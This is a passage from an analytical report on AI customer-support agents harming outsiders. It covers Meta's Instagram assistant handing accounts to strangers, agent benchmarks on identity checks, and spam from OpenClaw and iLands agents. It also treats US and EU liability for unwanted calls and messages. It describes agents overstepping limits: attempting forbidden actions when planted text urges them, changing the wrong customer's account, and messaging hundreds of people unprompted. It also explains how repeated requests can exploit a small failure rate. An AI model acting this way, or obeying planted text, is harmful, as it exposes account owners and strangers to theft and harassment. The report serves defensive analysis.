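Mellafe Zuvic adds that the approved list must come from outside the model and stay fixed throughout the conversation. This condition matters here, because press reports describe the assistant as linking the new address to the account before the reset. If an assistant can put a stranger's address on the list, a later comparison with the list will succeed. Linking an address therefore needs proof at least as strong as resetting a password does. (Meta's own description is slightly different: the system sent the link to an address that had never been associated with the account.)

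A company could instead ask the model to judge whether a request seems legitimate, but models are poorly suited to this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. In a test of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, researchers planted text that presented a forbidden action as necessary for the model's task. The 12 cheaper models, the sort a company might choose to serve many customers, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 leading models. Some leading models almost never attempted it.

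Those rates don't apply directly to Instagram, where nobody needed to hide text in a document. But even a model that refused 99% of improper requests would let through 200 out of 20,000, while a working check that the addresses match would stop them all.

Code can fail too. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's program let through a payment whose amount wasn't a valid number. Meta blamed "a bug in a separate code path", and Stone said some "internal back-end checks failed", which suggests that Meta had checks but one route to a reset bypassed them. The check is therefore safest inside the system that changes the account, where every request has to pass through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation. If each support tool does its own checking, one faulty tool can expose every account it can reach.

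### A manipulated model or a missing check

Most press reports said that hackers had tricked the assistant. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reported that they had done so repeatedly. The same description appears in research on AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reproduces an incident record in which hackers exploited the chatbot by "tricking it into resetting passwords". Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade.

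Meta blamed an ordinary software bug. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," it wrote to Nebraska, and Stone told The New York Times that the AI agent wasn't the cause. Meta had an interest in this explanation because it had just introduced an AI agent that other businesses could use for customer service.

But people with no such interest came to a similar view. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes widely about language models, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, an attack that uses text to make a model depart from its instructions. He saw the mistake as connecting a support bot to account recovery in a way that let one request take over an account (Willison, 2026).

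The missing check explains the thefts better than manipulation of the model does. The requests that reporters saw were short and plain, with no elaborate deception. Strangers could have stolen the same accounts through a web form with boxes for a username and an email address, if Meta had connected it to the same faulty process.

Meta had let the assistant start password resets for people it hadn't identified, without making sure that the check behind it worked, so the company's explanation that the tool "functioned as intended" is true at most in a narrow technical sense. Meta also hasn't published the assistant's instructions, so it's unclear what the company intended the model to do. If Meta instructed the model to confirm who owned an account, the model failed as well.

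Automation may also have made the thefts easier to repeat. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity first. Goldin's comparison is a reminder that staff don't always do so, and criminals have long talked them into handing over accounts. But staff who handled hundreds of these requests a day might have noticed so many people asking to move valuable usernames to new addresses. Meta advertised that its assistant typically replied in under five seconds, and nobody had to review a request before the reset link went out.

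The two explanations lead to different fixes. A company that blames only manipulation might train its model to flag more requests as suspicious, which would leave the same gap in the next tool that uses the process. Meta promised the right fix, which was to check the address against the account's existing information before starting any reset.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, usually a one-time code from the owner's phone. Meta told Nebraska that someone who had reset a password could log in only if the owner hadn't turned this feature on. The hackers also said on Telegram that their method had failed against every account with a second factor, and they had little reason to understate what it could do, since they were boasting about it. Krebs on Security concluded that even codes sent by text message would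 probably have blocked the method.

Several early reports said the opposite. Quartz (2026) wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, and MacRumors wrote that it appeared to do so in some cases. Wong said she had lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication switched on.

Meta's breach figures can't settle the disagreement. If the national total follows the Nebraska definition, it counts only accounts without two-factor authentication and would omit a theft like the one Wong described. Meta says the second factor blocked logins but not password resets, so some people who reported a bypass may have had their password changed without anyone getting into their account. Two-factor authentication probably stopped most of the attempted thefts, but a few exceptions remain unexplained.

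The protection worked only if owners had already turned it on. Techlicious notes that many of the prominent victims were dormant accounts, which often lack it. Probably nobody was watching those accounts for warnings either.

### Account owners as outsiders

Unlike many victims of the help desk floods, the Instagram victims had accounts with the company. But they took no part in the conversations in which the assistant gave those accounts to the requesters, and they found out afterwards.

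The account owners couldn't have avoided the risk by not using AI features. Techlicious explains that this was Meta's support system, separate from the optional Meta AI chatbot, and that Meta had switched it on for every account with no way to opt out. Meta's product page includes a safety tip that only a user can start a chat with the assistant. This helps people spot impostors who contact them in Meta's name, but it didn't stop a stranger from starting a chat about somebody else's account.

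The thefts could also expose the owners' friends and customers, because a thief who got into an account could read its private messages, including those they had sent. In some cases the thief could also get into the owner's linked Facebook or Threads account. Meta planned to notify the account owners, but the people who had written to them may never learn that a stranger could have read their messages.

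After a theft, the owner had to use the same support system that had helped the thief. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human. According to CPO Magazine, one victim wrote on X that they had spent six hours trying to reach a person, while Meta's AI support gave them four broken links in a row.

Meta said in December 2025 that AI had raised the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by more than 30% that year. This is a relative increase, and Meta didn't give the starting rate. The rate could have risen from about 10% to 13%, or from about 60% to 78%.

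Meta reported the breach to attorneys general in several states. According to Maine's listing, Meta did not offer victims identity theft protection. No regulator's penalty or lawsuit over the Instagram thefts appears to have become public by early December 2026.

A separate case may suggest what victims could expect in court. Facebook users locked out of their accounts by hackers are suing Meta in the US for breach of contract, and they had amended their complaint three times when Meta again asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026), the users rely on a statement that they can delete their content "at any time", and Meta argues, among other things, that this doesn't amount to the guarantee their claim needs. If the court agrees, people who lost Instagram accounts may also struggle to show that Meta broke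 a promise to them.

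## AI support agents that write and send messages themselves

Meta's support assistant harmed people by changing who could get into their accounts. Many AI support agents mostly answer questions and send messages, as auto-responders do. But a language model now makes choices that an auto-responder's operator made in advance.

### A customer asks for a copy of a chat

Suppose a customer has been chatting with an online shop about a late parcel and wants a copy of the chat by email. With an auto-responder, she types her address into a box, and the program sends a preset email with the chat below it. If the shop uses an AI support agent instead, she can ask, "Could you send this to me and my husband?" The model fills in the recipients, subject and text, and an email tool sends the message.

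| Question | Auto-responder | AI support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipient? | Whoever fills in the address box | The model, from what the customer says, unless the operator fixes the address |
| Who chooses the words? | The operator, apart from the copied chat | The model, partly from what the customer has written |
| What limits the number? | One email per form | Only the limits the operator puts on the email tool |
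| Whose authority does it use? | The company's, to send mail | The company's, to send mail and often to look up orders or change accounts |

The operator can prevent the model from choosing who receives a message. Dartmouth's *Email Tool*, part of the university's chat service, can send email only to the logged-in user's address. A shop that also helps people who can't log in could send emails only to addresses it has already confirmed.

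The wording of a message is harder to control. Zendesk removed the text of a request from its first confirmation, but a shop can't do the same when a customer asks for a copy of a chat, because the copy has to include what she wrote. A model may also rephrase a stranger's claims so that they read like a statement from the company, and a filter that looks for copied text would miss them. One solution is to send a fixed email saying that the copy is ready, and require a login to read the chat.

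Unlike an auto-responder, an agent doesn't send a fixed number of messages for each one it receives. It might write to both spouses, try again after an error, and follow up the next day to ask whether the parcel came.

The agent's wider authority also makes a misdirected email more serious. If the agent looked up the order during the chat, the emailed copy may contain the customer's home address and a list of what she bought.

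The researcher Inti De Ceukelaire told the DEF CON security conference in August that some chatbots' transcript feature could send a stranger's text to other people from the company's address (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*). De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, by testing customer service chatbots. Heaton mentions no victims.

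### Do agents keep to identity rules?

A company can instruct its agent to verify every customer before acting. Researchers test whether agents follow such instructions in simulated customer service, where a second language model usually plays the customer.

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The agent has a written policy and a set of tools that can change a database. It passes a task if the database ends up exactly as it should and its replies contain the required information.

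This scoring can miss a skipped identity check. If the simulated customer is the account's owner, an agent that never asks for proof can leave the database in the same state as one that does, and both pass. *Lost in Simulation* also argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a harder test called τ-Banking. The agent works for a fictional bank whose products and rules fill 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. To verify a customer, the agent needs two of four details (date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address), not just a name.

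In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a single try. Even when the researchers gave the agent the documents it needed, the best score was 39.7%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, called it "far from solved" on its *tau knowledge* page when the best score was about 37%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists higher scores, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 99.3% on a telecom troubleshooting test from the same family, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

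These figures all measure whether an agent completed the whole task, not only the identity check. An agent that verifies a customer correctly but then orders the wrong card fails. So a bank can't use a score, whether 51% or 99%, to estimate how many impostors its agent would let in.

Some newer tests cover identity checks. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), callers phone a fictional bank about their cards. Before the agent reveals or changes anything, a caller must give the last four digits of a card, their name, and either the address or the phone number on file. The scoring can record whether the agent verified the caller before acting, and some of the 100 scenarios pressure the agent to skip verification. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats opening an account based on a name alone as a violation, and has a separate category for agents that give in to emotional appeals or false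 claims of authority.

*SudoBench* (2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a list of client contacts to a colleague. The memo is identical in both tasks, but the system has confirmed who wrote it in the first and couldn't in the second. The agent should send the email only in the first. An agent that always obeys or always refuses gets one task in each pair wrong.

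Scoring has also become stricter. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking in its overall index with a test of business workflows, including support, in which a task scores zero if the agent violates any guardrail.

### When two customers share a name

An agent can follow its identity rule and still harm an outsider if the rule doesn't single out one person. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* by changing the shop in τ-bench, where a search tool finds customers by name and zip code. For 87 tasks, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first. The second customer never took part in the conversation, so any change to their account harmed an outsider.

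The original search tool returned only the first match. When that match was the second customer, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. In more than 90% of conversations, they revealed something from the second customer's records, such as an email address or order number. Two of the newest models, which ran 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

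Zhao and colleagues then tried three other search tools. The figures below are for simulated customers who knew their own street address, averaged over both orders in which the two customers could appear.

| What the search tool did | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returned both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
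| Returned both, with addresses partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returned an account only if the street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one matching customer in the database, the agents completed 66.0% of tasks, so the street check did not measurably reduce task completion. Partly hiding the addresses led agents to ask customers which address was theirs and read out both options. This revealed the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where it could happen.

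The researchers set up the collision behind these percentages, so the figures don't estimate how often real shops make the mistake. Of the 418 search tools whose code they examined, only four clearly returned just the first match, and three of those belonged to benchmarks. The street check gives access to anyone who knows the street, such as a neighbour or former partner, so Zhao and colleagues say a real shop would still need authentication.

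A better model can't always solve this problem, and a short mathematical argument shows why. Suppose a database contains either one matching record or two, but every search the agent may run gives the same results, with the same probabilities, in both cases. The agent then has nothing on which to base a different decision:

P(acts before asking, given one match) = P(acts before asking, given two matches)

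In a separate set of tasks, three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) behaved as this predicts. When a search showed one record but gave a count of two matches, they looked up the second and never went ahead without asking. When the result gave no sign of a second record, they went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. Adding an instruction to be careful didn't help the agents tell the two cases apart, because it made them hesitate about equally in both.

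Likewise, if an impostor types exactly what the real customer would have typed, and the company's systems supply no other evidence, even a perfect model has no basis for treating the two differently.

### Why a high average is weak protection

Benchmarks usually report how often an agent succeeds. A company serving honest customers can tolerate a small failure rate, because most failures are inconveniences that staff can fix. But a stranger who wants to misuse the agent can keep asking until it fails once.

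If an agent grants an improper request with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is 0.7%, the share of tasks that the best model failed in the telecom test. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 50% over 100 attempts and about 97% over 500.

τ-Banking's repeated trials show that real attempts aren't independent. Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent completed the same task four times out of four, and no model exceeded 13.4%. That is low, but a model with a 25.5% chance of success on every task would manage it only 0.4% of the time. Agents evidently do some tasks reliably and fail others nearly every time. Improper requests may follow the same pattern, where an agent refuses most kinds however often someone asks but grants a few kinds almost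 always. An average rate wouldn't reveal those few kinds, which a determined stranger has good reason to look for.

The benchmarks also miss floods of messages, because they score one conversation at a time. If 1,000 conversations each end with the shop emailing a copy of the chat to the address it was given, an agent could score 100% while the owner of that address gets 1,000 emails. Detecting this requires counting messages across conversations, and the model in any single conversation has no access to the others unless the operator gives it that information.

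### Too many messages without an attacker

Two cases from 2026 show what agents can do when nothing limits their messages. Neither involved customer service or an attacker.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer and can act without waiting for a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used it to send himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

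Boyd had chosen to run OpenClaw, but the people in his contacts hadn't. A cap of ten messages a day would still have allowed a daily digest and would have limited the damage, whatever the fault in the software. A list of approved recipients would have protected the contacts completely.

The second case involved far more agents. They ran on iLands, a platform where people set up AI agents to look for paid work online. The agents pay for their own computing with tokens, according to an explanation by the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, reproduced in Smith (2026). Each agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, worth about a dollar per thousand, and spends about 230 a day, so an agent with no income goes dormant after roughly two to six weeks. A single $25 job would keep an agent running for more than three months, so writing to one more stranger was nearly always worthwhile for the agent.

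In September 2026, the agents emailed journalists, lawyers and academics around the world. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen offers in three days, mostly to do the writer's research for around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way.

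Tang apologised and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. This is plausible because iLands had more than 70,000 active agents by 16 September, according to *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026). If only one agent in 1,750 had independently identified Sebo as a promising customer and emailed him once, he would have received 40 emails.

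A limit on each agent would therefore have done little to protect him, like a limit on each company in the help desk floods. But iLands, like Zendesk, ran the shared platform and could count the messages going to a single address. Tang said the company was reviewing such a check, along with rate limits and controls to stop further contact.

The company had already added an unsubscribe link, but people could use it only after the first email arrived, and they had to opt out themselves. The agents' promises were less reliable, since Antipov reports that some said they wouldn't write again without a reply and then repeated their offers. A block in the email system would have stopped further emails regardless of what the model wrote.

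The iLands emails were also harder to filter than the help desk confirmations, because each agent could look up its recipient and write a different message, whereas Zendesk's verification emails share a subject line. Emails that an AI support agent composes itself could also be hard for an outsider to filter, even if every one is polite and accurate.

### Research on amplification counts the operator's costs

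Most research on amplification in AI agents examines how much an attacker can make the operator spend, which researchers call denial of wallet. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent's model usually reprocesses the whole history of a task at every step. If the first step involves 1,000 tokens and each later step adds 1,000 more, the model processes 55,000 tokens over ten steps.

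In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much text an agent processes, and what that costs, when an outside service it relies on returns bloated results. In the worst of 243 runs, the model processed 14,293 times as much text as in its first step. The most expensive session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a normal one. Limits on history size, repeated steps and total spending stopped all 41 attacks they were tested against. The researchers also cite studies that found increases in token use of up to 658-fold and 142-fold under other conditions.

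These multipliers can't be used as a reflector's amplification factor, which depends on what reaches the victim. An agent could process 14,000 times the usual text, leaving the operator with a large bill, and send an outsider only one email. It could also send 50 short messages for a few cents, which would barely show up in a study of costs. A spending limit therefore protects outsiders only when it happens to limit the messages they receive.

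The wider literature has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues sort threats to agents into 17 families, including jailbreaking, faulty tool use and social engineering, but none is specifically about flooding or harassing people outside the conversation. The experiment with two customers of the same name measures harm to an outsider, but it counts wrong account changes and leaked data, not unwanted messages. A comparable test for floods could run many simulated help desks at once and count how many messages reach one address per request.

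### Has anyone been harassed this way?

None of these studies and news reports documents sustained harassment of an outsider through an AI support agent. De Ceukelaire's findings came from tests. The OpenClaw and iLands messages reached people who hadn't asked for them, but they came from other kinds of agents and involved no attacker. The help desk floods did involve deliberate, repeated abuse, but the emails were prewritten replies.

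The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Someone who receives an unwanted email from a company's support address usually can't tell whether a template or a language model produced it, and has little reason to ask. The company could find out from its logs, but it might never look if it sent only one or two of the messages.

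## Calls and texts to a number someone else typed in

An American who gets an unwanted email from a company's AI support agent can usually do little about it in court. If the agent phones them instead, they may be able to claim $500 or more per call, even if the company believed the person had asked for the call.

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991 after many complaints about telemarketing. Except in an emergency, a company may not call a mobile phone with an automatic dialling system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the "called party", according to the statute's text on GovInfo. The Act also protects numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry from sales calls.

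### Whose consent counts

A customer of Credit One Bank gave the bank his mobile number and agreed to calls. About two years later, the number passed to a woman who let her 11-year-old son use it. When the customer fell behind on his payments, firms working for the bank made 189 automated calls to the boy in less than four months, including eight in one morning.

The boy sued through his mother. The bank asked the trial judge to let the jury hear that a good-faith belief in consent was a defence, but the judge refused. The jury awarded $500 for each call, $94,500 in total, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in *N.L. v. Credit One Bank* (Bress, 2020).

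Judge Bress reasoned that the "called party" is the person the caller reaches. He borrowed another court's example, in which Smith means to phone Jones but mistypes the number and gets Perkins. Nobody would say Smith had called Jones. The statute also uses the phrase for the person who pays for the call, and that can't be someone whose phone never rang. Every federal appeals court that had addressed the question agreed.

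The same reasoning applies to web forms. A stranger can tick a consent box next to somebody else's number, but the company needs the consent of the person who answers. Manatt's *Wrong Number Suit Moves Forward in California* describes a case in which a property website allegedly sent Jamie Blalack 108 texts in a year, at least one addressed to "Harry". The company said it had consent but had texted the wrong number by accident. The court refused to dismiss the suit, according to National Law Review's *Wrong Party Consent is No Defense*.

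People who start the exchange themselves have a much weaker claim. TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing* (2026) reports that a court dismissed the case of a man who texted Delta's automated system, kept responding to it and then sued over its messages.

### When a voice counts as artificial

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice suggested skipping the state's primary election. On 8 February, the FCC (2024), the US communications regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the ruling applies even if a live person is on the line controlling the voice.

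The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*. Seven federal appeals courts had held that trial courts must follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025). The Supreme Court rejected that view 6–3. Trial courts must now interpret the statute themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", a phrase National Law Review's *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders* (2025) quotes from the decision.

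A judge could therefore decide that an AI voice isn't artificial, but this seems unlikely. "Artificial voice" is an ordinary description of computer-generated speech. A company might argue that Congress was thinking of recordings in 1991, not of software that listens and answers, but the statute lists artificial and prerecorded voices separately.

Courts have been less willing to accept other FCC readings of the TCPA. In 2026, a federal appeals court found no basis in the statute for the FCC's rule that consent to telemarketing calls must be in writing. Courts also disagree about texts. In January, the Ninth Circuit held that texts are "calls" under the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). A month later, a trial court in Georgia joined several others in ruling that people can't sue over texts under the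 Do Not Call rules, as Hogan Lovells' *District Courts Increasingly Divided on Whether the TCPA Allows Do-Not-Call Claims* reports.

The January decision also held that texting someone a video with a recorded voice doesn't count as a prerecorded-voice call if the recipient has to press play. An AI support agent that sends a voice clip by text might fall outside the ban for the same reason.

The FCC may loosen its rules too. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that in October 2026 the agency was considering a request to let political groups use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The law firm Wiley reports in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* that the FCC has also changed its rules for informational calls. Many support calls are informational, so companies shouldn't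 rely on older guidance about them.

### An unrequested call from an AI voice agent

No public case shows a stranger getting an AI voice support agent to call someone who never used it, but the statute makes it fairly clear how such a case would go. Suppose a stranger enters Maria's mobile number in an insurer's callback form and ticks the consent box, and a minute later the insurer's AI voice agent phones her.

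The insurer called Maria's mobile phone using an artificial voice, without an emergency or her consent. Unless the FCC has exempted that kind of call, she has a claim under the TCPA after the first one. The TCPA's ban covers more than sales calls, so it applies even if the agent only asks what help she needs. The ban wouldn't apply if Maria had phoned the insurer and an AI voice had answered, because the insurer wouldn't have made the call.

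Now suppose the stranger enters her number on 20 companies' forms and each company's agent calls three times:

20 companies × 3 calls × $500 = $30,000

Each company would owe $1,500. A court can triple the damages if a company broke the law willfully or knowingly, which would raise the maximum to $4,500 per company and $90,000 in total.

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,500, especially since the TCPA doesn't make the losing company pay the winner's legal fees. The incentive is much stronger in a class action, where one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. If a company receives 10,000 callback requests a month and 1% of them contain somebody else's number, its agent will make 200 unlawful calls by calling each wrong number twice. At $500 per call, that adds $100,000 in potential damages each month.

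Maria would also have to show that the voice was artificial. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* describes a plaintiff who got past the first stage of a suit by pointing to the speaker's unnatural tone, cadence and timing. As AI voices become more natural, plaintiffs will have fewer such flaws to point to. The company knows what software it used, but a plaintiff usually gets access to the company's records only after the suit passes that first stage.

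### How courts treat an honest mistake

A company often can't tell from a form that the number belongs to someone else. If that person sues, the company's good faith helps it more under some parts of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) than under others.

| | Ban on artificial-voice calls | Do Not Call rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Sales and other calls without consent | Sales calls to registered numbers and, in some courts, sales texts |
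| When the outsider can sue | After one call | After more than one from the same company within 12 months |
| Whether good faith is a defence | No, but it can prevent triple damages | Yes, if the company took due care and had reasonable procedures |
| Damages for each violation | $500, or the actual loss if greater | Up to $500, or the actual loss if greater |

Credit One argued that without a good-faith defence, companies would face constant risk from reassigned numbers. It noted that in 2018 the FCC had approved a database of these numbers and protection for callers who rely on it. Bress thought this weakened the bank's case, because callers would not need that protection if good faith were already a defence. The database also does little to catch someone else's number entered in a web form, since that number may have had the same owner for years.

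Good faith can still limit the damages. In a 2026 case described by National Law Review, the lender Credit Acceptance allegedly made prerecorded calls meant for a person named Cornelius but reached someone else. The judge let most of the suit proceed but dismissed the claim that the company had acted willfully.

The Do Not Call rules are more forgiving, as a Wisconsin case from April shows. American Home Shield, which sells home warranties, sent David Van Elzen four texts after receiving an online request with his name and phone number. He denied filling in the form and pointed out that he was a renter with no use for a home warranty, and that the email address on the form misspelled his name. The company suspected that he had filled it in himself so he could sue. He had filed twelve earlier TCPA suits, and a forensic examiner found that his laptop had been used to visit similar websites,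 though not American Home Shield's.

In *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026), Judge William Griesbach of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin ruled that only a jury could decide whether Van Elzen had consented. He still ended the case in the company's favour under the due-care defence, because the company had written procedures, trained staff and its own list of people not to contact, and it contacted only people it reasonably believed had agreed. If an AI voice agent had phoned Van Elzen and he had sued under the artificial-voice ban, the company couldn't have used this defence, and a jury would have had to decide who filled in the form.

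Judge Griesbach thought it "difficult to see how and why someone would submit Plaintiff's contact information" without his consent. The help desk floods show that strangers do submit other people's details on a large scale, sometimes for no obvious benefit. This makes it more plausible than the judge assumed that someone filled in this form without the plaintiff's consent, though it doesn't establish who did.

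### Outsiders and people who may have invited the calls

Some companies suspect that people pretend to be uninvolved third parties to collect damages. Chet Wilson of Oregon, whose phone number ends in seven nines, has filed more than 80 lawsuits since 2024. In one case, a man named Brian requested a loan on LendingTree and entered a false number to avoid spam, and the lender Reprise Financial texted Wilson at that number. In March 2026, the court refused to rule for Reprise before trial, according to TCPAWorld's *SHAMEFUL* (2026), a defence lawyer's scathing account of the case.

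Backman and Taub (2026), in *TCPA Defense Update*, describe what appears to be the same case. Brian admitted making up the number, and the judge ruled out triple damages because nothing showed that the company knew or should have known. If Brian's account is accurate, Wilson was a genuine outsider, whatever his reasons for having the number.

Another of his suits is more doubtful. An insurer alleged that Wilson, or someone acting for him, had entered his number on a website that offers insurance quotes. The form gave a woman's name, and a former FBI agent hired by the insurer couldn't find her. Wilson's lawyer denied that Wilson had submitted the number. The insurer's lawyer said the company had spent about half a million dollars on its defence. In August, a federal judge paused 14 of Wilson's other cases, saying he was concerned about possible fraud. He hadn't decided whether Wilson was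 responsible (Bernstein, 2026, *Judge halts Oregon man’s telemarketing lawsuits, cites fraud concerns*).

These disputes are expensive because an ordinary web form records little about who filled it in. If a company called only after someone entered a code sent to the number, it would have good evidence that the phone's user made the request.

### Email and European data protection law

Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main US law on commercial email, a company may send advertising to a stranger without prior consent as long as it follows certain rules, such as offering a way to opt out. Most of those rules apply only to messages whose main purpose is commercial, so they don't cover a plain confirmation of a support request. Individual recipients can't sue under the Act, which only government agencies and internet access providers can enforce.

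The person who counted 201 activation emails in 98 minutes would therefore have had no claim under CAN-SPAM, but could have claimed at least $100,500 under the TCPA for 201 artificial-voice calls made without consent. A flood of confirmation emails can still do harm, though there is some reason to regulate email less strictly than calls. A phone call interrupts people, and confirmed opt-in works only if a company may email an address it hasn't yet verified.

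European law focuses on the data rather than the type of message. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an email address or phone number is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, no matter who typed it into the form. The company needs a legal basis for using it. A stranger can't consent on the outsider's behalf, so the company would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in answering people who ask for help. That interest could plausibly justify one plain confirmation, but it is a much weaker argument for repeated messages or for any message after the outsider has objected.

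The outsider can also ask what data the company holds and where it came from, and can often have it deleted. The answers could help trace whoever entered the number, but someone contacted by 300 companies would have to ask each one separately.

The GDPR sets no fixed payment per message. To get compensation, an outsider must show that a breach of the regulation caused harm, which can include distress. The company is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible. Separate European rules generally require prior consent for marketing by email or automated call, so a company that adds an advertisement to its confirmation takes a bigger risk.

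### Who could be liable

American law is clearest about the operator's liability when an artificial voice phones someone who never agreed to be called. Credit One did not escape liability by hiring other firms to make the calls. Buying contact details from another company may not protect an operator either. Liberty Mutual bought a man's details from a reseller, and he says he never filled in the form they came from. In June 2026, a court let him sue on behalf of a class, according to TCPAWorld's *$30,000,000.00 Mistake* (2026).

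The requester is the most blameworthy but is harder to hold liable under the TCPA, which applies to whoever makes the call. A court might decide that someone who deliberately sets off 60 calls has made them, but no one tested that argument in these cases. State harassment laws may fit better. Either way, the outsider first has to identify the requester, and the evidence is usually in the companies' logs.

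The platform's liability is the least settled. A supplier that only rents out software can argue, as Zendesk did about its help desks, that its customers choose the settings. The argument is weaker if the supplier's own system dials the number and speaks, because the supplier then resembles the firms that phoned the boy for Credit One. He sued them too, but they settled before trial, so the appeals court never ruled on their liability. Under the GDPR, a platform that only handles data on an operator's instructions is liable for less than the operator. It owes compensation only if it breaches the duties the regulation places on such suppliers or departs from the operator's lawful instructions.

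## Safeguards compared across the cases

The cases differ in who chooses the recipient, who chooses the words, what limits the number of messages, and whose authority the system uses.

| Case | Who chooses the recipient? | Who chooses the words? | What limits the number? | Whose authority does it use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected network attacks | The attacker, by forging a source address | The server, though the contents hardly matter | Rate limits at each server, and QUIC's cap on bytes | The server's, to send traffic |
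| Automatic email replies | Whoever writes the return address | The responder's owner, plus a copied subject line | For holiday notices, about one a week to each address | The owner's, to send mail |
| Sign-up forms in 2016 | Whoever fills in the form | The mailing list or website | Often one confirmation per list, with no shared total | The list's, to send mail |
| Help desk floods of 2025 and 2026 | Whoever fills in the form | The company, plus the requester's title | Zendesk's rate limits, which let thousands through | The company's, to send mail |
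| Meta's support assistant | The requester, who gave a new address | Meta | Unknown, and one success was enough | Meta's, to reset passwords |
| AI support agents that email copies of chats | The model, unless the company fixes the address | The model, partly from the requester's text | Whatever limit the company puts on the email tool | The company's, to send mail and often to look up orders |
| iLands agents | The agent | The agent | Each agent's budget, with no total per recipient | The platform's, to send mail |
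| AI voice callbacks (no public case) | Whoever enters the number | The model | The company's own calling rules | The company's, to place calls |

In most of these cases the requester chooses the recipient, so the obvious first safeguard is to make requesters prove that they control the address. This did not protect the owners of the Instagram accounts, because the thieves gave their own addresses.

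### Proving the address before replying

Address verification stops anything after the first message, but each company still sends that message. It also inconveniences honest customers who miss the message or can't open it, and many of Zendesk's customers complained about this.

A company can reduce this burden by sending the verification email only to people who fill in a form without signing in, since they have no easier way to prove their address. Customers who have signed in don't need it. For customers who write from their own email accounts, sender authentication checks the address without any effort on their part. Passing that check is good evidence that the address is theirs, as long as their mail provider stops users from sending under each other's addresses.

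Suppose a company gets 10,000 genuine requests a month and 5% of customers miss the verification email. If every request comes through an anonymous form, 500 get stuck. If 60% of customers sign in and 25% write by email, only the remaining 1,500 need to click a link, and about 75 of them get stuck.

For callbacks, the company can text a code to the number and call only after the requester enters it. If the number belongs to someone else, that person gets a text instead of a call from an AI voice, though many such texts would also be a nuisance.

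### Fixed text that repeats nothing from the requester

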